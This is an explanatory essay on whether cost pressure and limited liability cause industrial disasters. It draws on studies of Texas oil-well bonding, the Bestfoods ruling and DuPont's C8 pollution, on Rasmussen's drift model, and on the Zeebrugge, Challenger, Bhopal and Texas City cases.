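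The argument that firms will spend on safety to avoid losing customers does not extend to accidents that harm strangers. Fishermen whose waters fill with oil, or families who live beside a chemical factory that explodes, were never the firm's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Share prices seem to confirm this. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but by roughly the amount of their legal penalties. If investors had also expected customers to leave, the shares should have fallen further. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) again found no significant loss from reputation, on average, in more recent data. A falling share price may well frighten a board into spending more on safety, but if it reflects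 only the fine, it will not make up for a fine that is smaller than the harm.

Market forces should therefore do most to promote safety where the victims are customers and the harm is sudden, public and easy to trace to a firm that expects to be in business for decades. Airlines come close to meeting these conditions, since a crash kills hundreds of passengers at once and may lead others to boycott the airline. Hopkins and Maslen observe that no airline would judge the safety of its aircraft by the number of staff injured in trips and falls.

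The economic explanation should fit best when a small firm's pollution slowly makes strangers ill. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) treats a firm's inability to pay in full for harm and the chance that nobody will sue it as two of the main considerations in choosing between lawsuits and direct safety rules.

BP falls between these extremes. Its accidents were sudden and easy to trace, and its shareholders had a lot to lose. But many of the people harmed were not its customers, and the managers who set maintenance budgets could expect to move on within a few years. For a company like this, a larger fine would help only if the owners responded by changing what they paid their managers for.

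## Are firms more dangerous when they can escape the cleanup bill?

An oil well earns most of its money early, but at the end somebody has to pay to plug it with concrete, which keeps oil, gas and other pollutants out of the air and groundwater. US law makes the operator pay, but by then the well earns nothing and the operator may have no other assets. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes such laws as a bargain in which operators profit from damaging land now and promise to make expensive repairs later. Oil wells are therefore a good test of the theory that firms which can't pay for harm take too little care to prevent it.

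### How a well loses its owner

Suppose an old well will earn another $60,000 before it runs dry and will then cost $40,000 to plug. To a large company that will still exist by then, the well is worth $20,000. To a small firm with no other assets, it is worth up to $60,000, because the owners can take out the profits as they come and let the firm go bankrupt when the well has to be plugged. If the large company sells the well for $35,000, both firms gain, and the public will eventually have to pay the $40,000 to plug it. If the well had only $25,000 left to earn, the large company would be better off giving it away.

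A company that sells its oil wells can still be left with the cleanup costs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcies Fueling Environmental Crisis at Abandoned Oil Wells* (2021), some bankrupt producers have shifted multimillion-dollar plugging costs to the wells' previous owners. More than 260 US oil producers filed for bankruptcy over six years.

The economist Judson Boomhower found that small firms in Texas tend to specialise in wells that produce little. Around 2000, two-fifths of Texas producers had revenues of less than about $86,000 a year. The state spends about $23,000 when it has to plug a well and clean up the site itself, so a firm of that size with a few dry wells could easily owe more than it had. The state pays more than a responsible operator would, partly because some operators throw junk down the hole before they leave.

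Bankruptcy does not cancel a company's duty to plug its wells. IEEFA's *Cleaned Out*, an energy-finance institute's primer on bankruptcy, explains that cleanup has high priority among a bankrupt company's debts. But that priority helps little when, as the restructuring lawyer Kelli Norfleet puts it in Haynes Boone's *Norfleet in Inside Climate News* (2026), "the money is gone". Lawyers also present bankruptcy as a way for oil companies to limit their liabilities. In *Restructuring Options*, Scannell and Peters (2026) recommend it to struggling operators with large plugging liabilities as a way to "manage and dispense with litigation claims".

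When Weatherly Oil and Gas filed for bankruptcy in 2019, it was abandoning several hundred Texas wells, many of which had produced nothing for years. Energy Bulletin, which reported the case, put the number of unplugged abandoned wells nationwide at about 2.1 million. State data imply that plugging and cleanup would cost governments $151.3 billion, far more than the bonds operators have posted, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. The true cost is probably higher, because regulators have yet to find many *orphaned wells*, which their owners left unplugged. Texas alone knew of about 8,500 in 2025, according to the Permian Basin Petroleum Association's *Texas bill sets 15-year limit for inactive oil and gas wells*.

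### What happened when Texas demanded bonds

A state can protect itself by requiring firms to provide *financial assurance* for cleanup in advance, in the form of a bond, deposit or insurance policy. In DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms*, Rob Schuwerk of the think tank Carbon Tracker says states have the most bargaining power before they grant a drilling permit.

In June 2001, Texas passed a law that extended an insurance requirement to all its oil and gas producers. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set each firm's premium by its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. So a firm with few assets and a bad record now had to pay for its risk every year.

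In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this law to measure how much the possibility of bankruptcy had mattered. Each firm needed a bond from its first annual licence renewal after February 2002, and firms could not choose their renewal month. So for a year, some firms had to have bonds while otherwise similar firms did not. The law should also have made little difference to large companies, which could already pay for their own cleanups.

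The share of producers leaving the industry, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows a clear difference by size. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

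Among the smallest four-fifths of producers, output fell by about 5% when a firm became subject to the requirement. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the year of the phase-in, the smallest three-fifths of producers transferred 12.8% of their high-quality sites to new operators, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests it may have done more harm than good.

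The requirement cut the number of wells orphaned by firms leaving the industry from about 16 a month to about three. Boomhower estimates very roughly that each orphaned well does $120,000 of damage, mostly through the risk to groundwater, so 13 fewer a month would prevent nearly $19 million of damage a year. Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging idle wells also fell, by about a quarter overall and a third among smaller firms, with no meaningful change among large firms.

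This is strong evidence for the cost-shifting claim as it applies to abandoned wells. Texas operators knew how to plug a well in both 2001 and 2003, so better engineering can't explain the improvement. A nationwide shock doesn't seem to explain it either, because a comparison with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such law, gives similar estimates for exits and orphaned wells. Texas's other new rules at the time were mostly procedural, such as one allowing firms to file drilling permits electronically.

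It is less clear whether the worst firms planned to avoid cleanup costs or were just badly run. Many left the industry instead of improving, but that could have happened in either case, because an insurer would charge both kinds of firm a high premium. Boomhower's results show that making firms answerable for cleanup reduced the harm, but some of that harm may have come from poor management.

Financial assurance can also drive out a small firm that would have run its wells safely, because insurers charge more than the losses they expect to pay. Hou (2021), in *Limited liability and investment*, argues on theoretical grounds that making firms pay for all their harm can stop worthwhile projects when outsiders also get much of the benefit. Boomhower nevertheless regards financial assurance as an important tool for regulating dangerous industries, according to UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor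 Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*.

### When the parent company is not liable

Large companies can limit their losses by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, a separate company they own. If a cleanup bankrupts the subsidiary, the parent normally loses only what it had invested. Cleaning up a site on the US priority list of toxic sites costs $43 million on average. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes owners and operators pay, but it didn't specify when a parent company counted as an operator, and the federal appeals courts disagreed. Some held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary, or even if it could have. Others held it liable only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud.

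The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998 that a parent company is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budgets would not be enough.

The ruling gave parent companies new protection in regions that held about half of the country's reporting plants, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of regions using the toxic releases that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003. They controlled for anything that affected a whole company or a particular chemical in a given year. Releases to the ground, the main concern of Superfund, rose by 5 to 9% in the regions with new protection relative to the others. For subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, the increase was about 17%.

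Several other results suggest that the ruling was responsible. It should not have affected plants with no parent company, and those plants did not increase their releases. Releases to air and water, which Superfund cleanups mostly don't deal with, showed no clear change. Akey and Appel also found that the increase came from subsidiaries with poor credit scores, as one would expect, since a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay.

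The plants became about 15 to 17% less likely to adopt process changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. They did not produce more or employ more people.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 2018 draft of the paper put the increase at 10%. Plants report their own releases, and nearly 85% of the records show no release to the ground. Any percentage change is therefore sensitive to how the researchers handle the zeros, although Akey and Appel got similar results with a different method. Investors' reactions are also ambiguous. Shares in the most exposed companies gained about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing but did not move in response to the decision. Akey and Appel think investors had already guessed the outcome.

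The ruling removed only part of the threat of liability, because the subsidiaries remained liable for their own pollution. That may partly explain why the increase was only 5 to 9%, which may seem small for a theory meant to explain most disasters.

### DuPont and the value of delay

A firm can also escape the cleanup bill without going bankrupt. DuPont, one of the largest and most respected companies in America, avoided most of the cost of its pollution because the bill came decades later.

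The company used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s it knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area, and tests found C8 in it. Executives then met to decide whether to stop using C8, install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

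In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used company documents that emerged in lawsuits to calculate what each choice would have been worth. All amounts below are discounted to 1984, so money paid later counts for less.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 | about $1.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours, on a cautious estimate | $369 million |
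| Fines, settlements and related costs that DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

The incinerator would have been an excellent investment for society, since it cost about a twentieth as much as the harm. But it would have been worth building for DuPont only if the chance of having to pay the $100 million was above 19%. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, but most of it came in 2017, and at 1984 interest rates a dollar due in 33 years was worth about five cents. If the company had expected to pay the same sum immediately, the incinerator would have been worth building even if the chance of having to pay was only slightly above 2%.

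Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives thought the chance was as high as 19%. The residents won because of four unlikely events. Their lawyer normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the residents' lawyers spent settlement money on a blood study of some 65,000 people, which helped link C8 to six diseases. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

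This calculation probably underestimates the chance of exposure. It covers only the way the truth came out, and a journalist, a regulator or a different lawyer might have uncovered it another way. But the plant had been releasing C8 since 1951, and an incinerator installed in 1984 could not have removed the liability for those earlier years. The incinerator would therefore have saved DuPont less than the full $100 million, which makes the decision not to build it look even more profitable.

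A more serious objection is that the executives may have misjudged the danger. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly prove a conscious decision to harm people, but they reply that DuPont chose not to find out more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Economic pressure therefore caused some of the company's ignorance.

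The people who made the decision had even less to fear than the company. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. In a 2017 version of the study, the researchers also concluded that polluting was rational for the company under reasonable assumptions about the chance of detection. But this is a single case, and they make no claim about how common such decisions are.

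### From slow harm to sudden accidents

Most of this evidence concerns pollution and abandonment, which differ from explosions in ways that matter to the theory. An operator who abandons a well knows that it will stay unplugged, whereas one who skimps on maintenance may believe that nothing will go wrong. A company also can't conceal an explosion for thirty years, as it might with pollution. Finally, abandoning a well costs the operator nothing, while an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and stops production.

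These differences suggest that escaping the cleanup bill should matter less for sudden accidents, unless the accident could cost many times what the firm owns, as with the utility's nuclear plant in Shavell's example.

Boomhower measured one kind of sudden accident, the blowout, which is an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. The number of blowouts per active drilling rig in Texas fell by about 69% after the 2001 law, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. If the law caused this drop, it prevented accidents about as effectively as it prevented abandonment.

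The blowout result is weaker than the others, however. Only half of the records included a permit number that reliably identified the operator, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals. These totals don't show whether the improvement came from small firms, and the findings on exits and orphaned wells are so convincing because they contrast small firms with large ones. Blowouts are also rare, with 533 on record in Texas between 1990 and early 2014. The measured fall in blowouts begins when the law passed, nine months before any firm needed a bond under it. Some firms may have prepared early, but drilling could also have become safer for other reasons.

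Akey and Appel's data cannot show whether firms have more accidents when they can escape the cleanup bill, because releases to the ground include both accidental spills and routine disposal in landfills and injection wells. Akey and Appel cite a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin that found fewer environmental accidents where polluters were liable regardless of fault.

Slow harm from an abandoned site can also lead to a sudden accident. In Pennsylvania, methane from orphaned wells has collected in basements and septic tanks and blown up houses. A disaster can also leave lasting contamination, as it did at Bhopal.

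## How does pressure to save money become a physical failure?

The oil operators who abandoned their wells knew what they were leaving undone. It is often hard to find anyone who knowingly made such a choice before an explosion or a sinking. Managers ask for savings, workers find quicker ways to do their jobs, and eventually something breaks. In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, the Danish researcher who distrusted tallies of human error, proposed a model of how pressure to save money leads to an accident.

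### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen points out that instructions never specify everything about a job. A crew unloading a ferry can work in many orders, at different speeds, with more or less checking. He pictures these ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the organisation fails financially. Beyond the second, it takes more effort than people can keep up. Beyond the third, it is so careless that a slip may cause an irreversible accident.

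Managers ask for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both move the work toward the boundary of safe operation, even if nobody involved wants less safety. Only the managers' pressure is mainly about money. Workers would still look for ways to save themselves trouble in an organisation with no budget worries, so in this model, economics is not the only cause.

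The movement happens through small experiments, as people adjust to conditions that change from day to day. Rasmussen compares these adjustments to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Suppose a short-staffed crew skips a check, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each time. If the crew skips the check 200 times, it has an 82% chance of seeing no accident, and it saves time on every occasion. The crew will probably conclude from experience that the check was a waste of effort. *Drift* is this gradual movement of everyday practice toward the limit of safe operation, in steps that each look reasonable.

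Adding a safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt to it. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock brakes as examples, and a driver who trusts the brakes may well drive faster. Safety campaigns move work away from the boundary, but only while they last. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it, partly because a large margin that nobody understands is likely to shrink under pressure.

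### Why the lost margin is hard to see

Dangerous systems usually have several safeguards, so that if one fails, another will prevent an accident. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. A drawback is that a safeguard can stop working without causing an accident.

Suppose a ferry has three independent safeguards, each maintained by a different department, and sinks only if all three fail on the same sailing. Each safeguard fails on 1 sailing in 100 when its department is careful and on 1 in 10 when its department is lax. The ferry makes 1,000 sailings a year.

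| Departments that have let things slip | Chance that all three safeguards fail on one sailing | Expected sinkings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 1,000 years |
| One | 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 years |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 years |
| All three | 1 in 1,000 | One a year |

Each department sees only that its own safeguard fails more often than before and that no harm results. The last department to relax its safeguard does exactly what the other two did earlier, but this time the expected rate of sinkings rises from one in ten years to one a year. Whether its shortcut is safe depends on what people elsewhere have already done, which the department may have no way of knowing.

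By this stage an ordinary lapse can sink the ship. Rasmussen argues that preventing that lapse would only have postponed the accident until another triggered it.

He blames Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl on drift under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent errors. In the top row of the table, a sinking would be a freak coincidence, and an inspector who came aboard the month before would probably have found everything in order. In the bottom row, the same inspector would have found all three safeguards in poor shape. So the claim can be checked against records from before an accident, if they exist.

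### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the decks and the ship capsized within minutes. The accident killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), a summary from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch.

The assistant boatswain should have closed the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. As The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise* recounts, the official inquiry put more blame on his supervisors and a general culture of sloppiness at the ship's owner than on him. The ferry's builders had designed it to load and unload quickly on a competitive route, and had given it no watertight compartments.

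Rasmussen's diagram of the accident follows two lines of decisions. Those in the first line made the ship less stable than it should have been. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, freight companies routinely sent overloaded trucks, and the people in charge of passengers let too many aboard. Those in the second line affected how the crew sailed. Harbour designers had built different berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, so the docking procedure had to change when operations managers transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge. Those managers also put the crew under time pressure. The captain planned around the schedule, and the crew fell into unsafe working patterns and rules of thumb.

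Each party clearly gained something. A fuller truck carries more freight for the same fare, extra passengers buy extra tickets, and a quick turnaround leaves time for another crossing. With the doors shut, an overloaded ferry would normally still have reached port, and watertight compartments might have kept it upright even with the doors open. Several people, some of whom didn't work for the ferry company, had between them removed several of the ship's protections.

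Zeebrugge is good evidence that scattered decisions can combine into a disaster, but weaker evidence of drift, because Rasmussen's diagram gives no dates and no figures for how much each decision reduced stability. Some items in the diagram, such as the layout of the berths, were fixed and had not gradually become worse.

Rasmussen also found economic pressure above the company level. In a separate diagram, based on supertanker and ferry accidents, he describes how competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had neutralised the insurers and national authorities that might have restrained shipowners. An insurer afraid of losing a customer may not charge more even for a danger it can see. Shipowners also had influence over the classification societies, which certify ships as sound.

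### Did NASA gamble with Challenger?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber *O-rings* sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. That morning was cold, and a seal failed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

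Many people concluded that managers had knowingly taken a risk, and the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains plenty of evidence to support them. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his superior's signature, and the first warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either.

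Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When gas burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. By the summer of 1985 the damage was bad enough that Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's flight had never heard of the constraint or the waivers.

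*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission as finding that managers had known, "or should have known", that the joints were hazardous. This leaves open the important question of whether they gambled on a hazard they knew about or failed to recognise it by mistake.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had gambled on Challenger, but she changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives. She had been looking for an organisation that broke its own rules, she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers".

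Vaughan concluded that NASA had undergone a *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. The first burned ring surprised engineers, but they studied it and decided that the joint could tolerate the damage, which set a precedent. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) explains that later warnings did not look like warnings to the people who received them. After some repairs, the next few flights came back undamaged, which suggested that the repairs had worked. A launch in January 1985 followed three freezing nights and showed the worst damage so far, but engineers thought such weather was unlikely to return. Later that year erosion appeared on every flight, but engineers expected it because they had adopted a procedure that pushed the rings into the right position, knowing that it would also cause more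 erosion.

A rocket with a 1 in 25 chance of blowing up on each launch has a better than one in three chance of surviving its first 24 launches. So a run of safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed at the time.

Vaughan cites several pieces of evidence against the idea that managers knowingly gambled. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch had themselves recommended flying with damaged rings in earlier years, and some of their colleagues favoured launching. All but two of the engineers agreed that the case against launching was flawed and unlikely to convince managers, since the charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and had given trouble at 75°F. And if managers had thought the cold was dangerous, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. Even 50°F was below the engineers' limit, which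 weakens this last argument slightly. But waiting a few hours would have been an easy way to reduce a risk that managers believed in.

She also found that NASA's managers had obeyed every rule for launch decisions. The commission accepted that the review process was followed "in a procedural sense". Obeying the rules is a weaker defence than it sounds, because they let Mulloy waive a constraint he had imposed himself.

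The biggest difficulty for Vaughan's account is the second O-ring. She reports that engineers felt safe because a backup ring would hold if the first one failed. Yet in December 1982 Marshall had reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, after tests showed that the second ring stopped working once the joint had opened. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch, told the commission that in bench tests the second ring kept its contact for the first 170 milliseconds. He called this his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. It was a narrow basis for the engineers' confidence, but that confidence was sincere and had some test data behind it. On the whole the evidence favours Vaughan, at least about the engineers.

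### What the budget and the schedule did

Vaughan writes that production pressures had "a tremendous impact" on everyone involved, but that they worked differently than most people supposed.

NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, partly by carrying commercial satellites, so it had to fly often. The Rogers Commission notes that in 1985 NASA was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine a year were already straining the system. According to Vaughan, budget cuts reduced the money for hardware, research, testing and staff. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", so it could no longer be tested as an experimental craft. Engineers could not hold up the schedule to find out why the joint behaved as it did, as long as they had figures showing that it was safe.

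The same pressure shaped the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before it began fuelling, because draining a full tank was slow and expensive. They divided the charts among themselves and never reviewed them together, which is partly why the charts contradicted one another. Marshall's managers then angrily criticized the charts. They would have had to defend the case to their superiors, and a 53°F limit would have applied to every later launch.

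Challenger therefore fits the definition of an engineering failure through missing knowledge, since nobody had good data on cold O-rings. But some of that knowledge was missing because of money and time. DuPont's ignorance about C8 had a similar origin, except that its executives put off a study they had been asked for, while NASA's engineers mostly thought they already understood the joint.

Cost had also influenced the choice of contractor. In 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and testing. The officials who chose it wrote that the technical criticisms were "readily correctable" and that correcting them would not eliminate Thiokol's large cost advantage. A more expensive bidder might have built a better joint.

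It is harder to show that Challenger would have survived without economic pressure. In 1980 a NASA review committee recommended full-scale firings of the booster at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. The shuttle program replied that completed and planned tests were enough, giving technical rather than financial reasons. Even the coldest of the recommended firings would have been warmer than the launch morning. The Rogers Commission thought that NASA might have coped with its schedule if it had kept the thorough procedures of the Apollo moon program (Los Angeles Times, 1986). By 1986 safety staff had so little standing that, the commission found, nobody thought to invite any of them to the teleconference about the cold. Vaughan writes that the same mistake could happen in any organisation, even under ideal conditions. If she is right, economic pressure made the normalisation of deviance worse at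 NASA but is not needed to produce it.

### Can the model predict anything?

Drift is a suspiciously easy explanation, because after almost any accident someone can arrange the earlier decisions into a path leading to it. If an organisation under heavy pressure has no accident, a believer in drift can reply that it hasn't reached the boundary yet. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure safety margins in organisations chosen before anything went wrong, and see whether the margins shrink faster where pressure is greater.

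*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces part of the model. The simulated organisation is under pressure to improve its performance, and it drifts toward the safety boundary in a variety of scenarios, much as Rasmussen predicted. This is a useful check that his ideas are consistent and that the pressures he describes are enough to cause drift. It can't establish that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built those pressures in.

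Rasmussen cites studies in which even the operators of nuclear power plants repeatedly modified their instructions. This supports his view that people improvise, but not that improvisation moves steadily toward danger. NASA's files are better evidence because people wrote them before the accident, without hindsight. They show managers and engineers gradually accepting burned rings. A burned ring surprised them at first, but they came to expect one on every flight. The burns themselves did not steadily deepen, and the one from 1981 remained the deepest ever found on a first ring in that type of joint.

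NASA's history also gives some support to Rasmussen's claim that removing one trigger only makes way for another. After Challenger, the agency redesigned the joint, replaced the managers responsible and tightened its rules, but according to Vaughan it left many of the organisational causes alone. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts after a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had been coming off for years, and that constraints on the agency, not all of its own making, had contributed to both losses. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

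Most organisations under pressure never have a disaster, and part of the reason may be luck. Even with all three safeguards in poor condition (the bottom row of the ferry table), 37% of ferries would get through a year without sinking. Another reason is that people resist the pressure. Vaughan points out that the same NASA managers had cancelled many launches before Challenger.

Organisations also differ in how quickly they learn that something is wrong. Rasmussen observes that falls and cuts are so common that a firm can judge its safety by counting them. Aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires are rarer, but investigators study each one and designers change the next aircraft or hotel. Nuclear meltdowns must be kept so rare that operators cannot rely on learning from them, so they must check each safeguard separately. This suggests the testable prediction that drift should be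 worst where accidents are rare and a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. An organisation that measures each safeguard should also keep more of its safety margin than one that is under the same pressure but counts only accidents.

Vaughan remarks, in comparing the two shuttle losses, that a gradual decline at least leaves time to step in. If the invented ferry company had logged every safeguard failure, each careless department would have seen about eight a month, up from one.

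## What do the best-known corporate disasters show?

People who blame accidents on economics usually cite the same few corporate disasters: the Bhopal gas leak, BP's refinery explosion at Texas City and its blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the fires in the Ford Pinto. These cases are not a fair sample because they are famous. But courts and official inquiries examined all five closely, so we can ask whether anyone knew of the hazard, whether an affordable remedy existed, whether someone rejected it to save money or time, and who expected to bear the loss.

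### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank until gas rushed out of a vent and drifted over the city. Official death counts range from about 3,800 to more than 5,000, and other estimates are much higher. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the Indian firm that ran the factory.

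Several safety systems were out of use that night. In June, managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the liquid cold. The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, was on standby. The flare tower, which should have burned the gas, was disconnected because a corroded pipe needed replacing. The water jets worked but could not reach as high as the vent.

Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal was losing money. Indian farmers had bought far less pesticide than the company expected, and by 1984 it wanted to sell the plant. Managers had cut the crew of the methyl isocyanate unit from twelve to six. The plant was likely to earn too little for its upkeep to seem worthwhile.

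Union Carbide had some warning. In 1982 engineers from its American headquarters inspected the Bhopal plant and listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major. The Indian subsidiary later reported that it had dealt with nearly all of them. In September 1984 a safety team at a sister plant in West Virginia warned that water could cause a runaway reaction in a tank of the same chemical, but nobody passed the warning on to Bhopal.

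It is less certain that the missing safeguards would have prevented the disaster. The scrubber and the flare could not have handled so much gas. Refrigeration was more likely to have worked, because the contents of a cold tank would have reacted more slowly and given the operators time to act. It was also cheap, since the plant already owned the equipment.

Union Carbide blames sabotage. In 1988 its consultant Ashok Kalelkar argued that a disgruntled worker had replaced a pressure gauge on the tank with a water hose. In the main rival account, workers were washing out nearby pipes without first inserting a metal disc to block the flow, and water leaked through the valves into the tank. Kalelkar replied that the water would have had to climb too high and pass too many closed valves.

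Union Carbide has never had to prove its claim of sabotage at a trial. Even if the claim is true, it explains only how the water got in, not why the plant's safeguards were out of use. A plant that stores a lethal liquid beside a crowded city needs safeguards that work after a mistake or a malicious act.

In 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, about a seventh of what the Indian government had demanded. More than half a million people eventually shared the money, which comes to less than $1,000 each before interest. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

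Others also had to clean up the site. The state government took it over in 1998, with the waste still there. Trucks removed 337 tonnes of stored toxic waste in January 2025, and an incinerator elsewhere in the state had burned it by mid-2025, at public expense. This was a small part of the problem, since two Indian research institutes had estimated in 2010 that the site had about 1.1 million tonnes of contaminated soil.

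Of the five disasters, Bhopal is the clearest case of harm falling on people outside the company. No known document shows that Union Carbide's managers expected this and made decisions on that basis, though DuPont's files come close to showing that its managers did so with C8. The disaster also hurt Union Carbide, which had to fight off a hostile takeover in 1985, sold many of its businesses and never recovered its former size, so its managers had probably misjudged the risk as well.

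### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. One instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum and shot out of the top of its tall, open stack. The vapour exploded, probably after an idling pickup truck backfired. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around office trailers, the nearest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

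Such releases should go to a flare, which burns them safely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the refinery's owners, first Amoco and then BP, kept the old stacks for about 15 years, mainly because of cost.

| Year | Opportunity to replace the stacks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Amoco's planners propose eliminating them | Amoco sets aside no separate funding, since no regulation seems likely to require it |
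| 1992 | The federal safety regulator cites a similar stack as unsafe | Amoco contests the citation, and the regulator withdraws it |
| 1993 | A new sewer project would replace all of them with flares | Amoco rejects the project, which would cost $400 million |
| 2002 | Engineers offer to make a new flare line big enough for this unit too | BP chooses a narrower pipe and saves $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | An environmental project considers sending this drum's discharge to a flare | The cost of the whole project rises from $6 million to $89 million, and BP cuts it back to what pollution rules require |

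When the engineers asked about the flare line, the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Discussing the environmental project, lead investigator Don Holmstrom said BP had kept the drum "to economize", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. Even the full $89 million project would have paid for itself if it had a 6% chance of preventing one such accident. This stack had already had eight serious releases of flammable material, so 6% does not seem high.

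The cuts at Texas City began with BP's chief executive in London, who in 1999 told the company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25%. The head of another BP refinery thought this unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, but Texas City came close to the target. Its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. An internal review in 2002 blamed the plant's poor condition on a decade of reduced maintenance spending, yet in late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut. The site's manager persuaded them to drop a little under half of it. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

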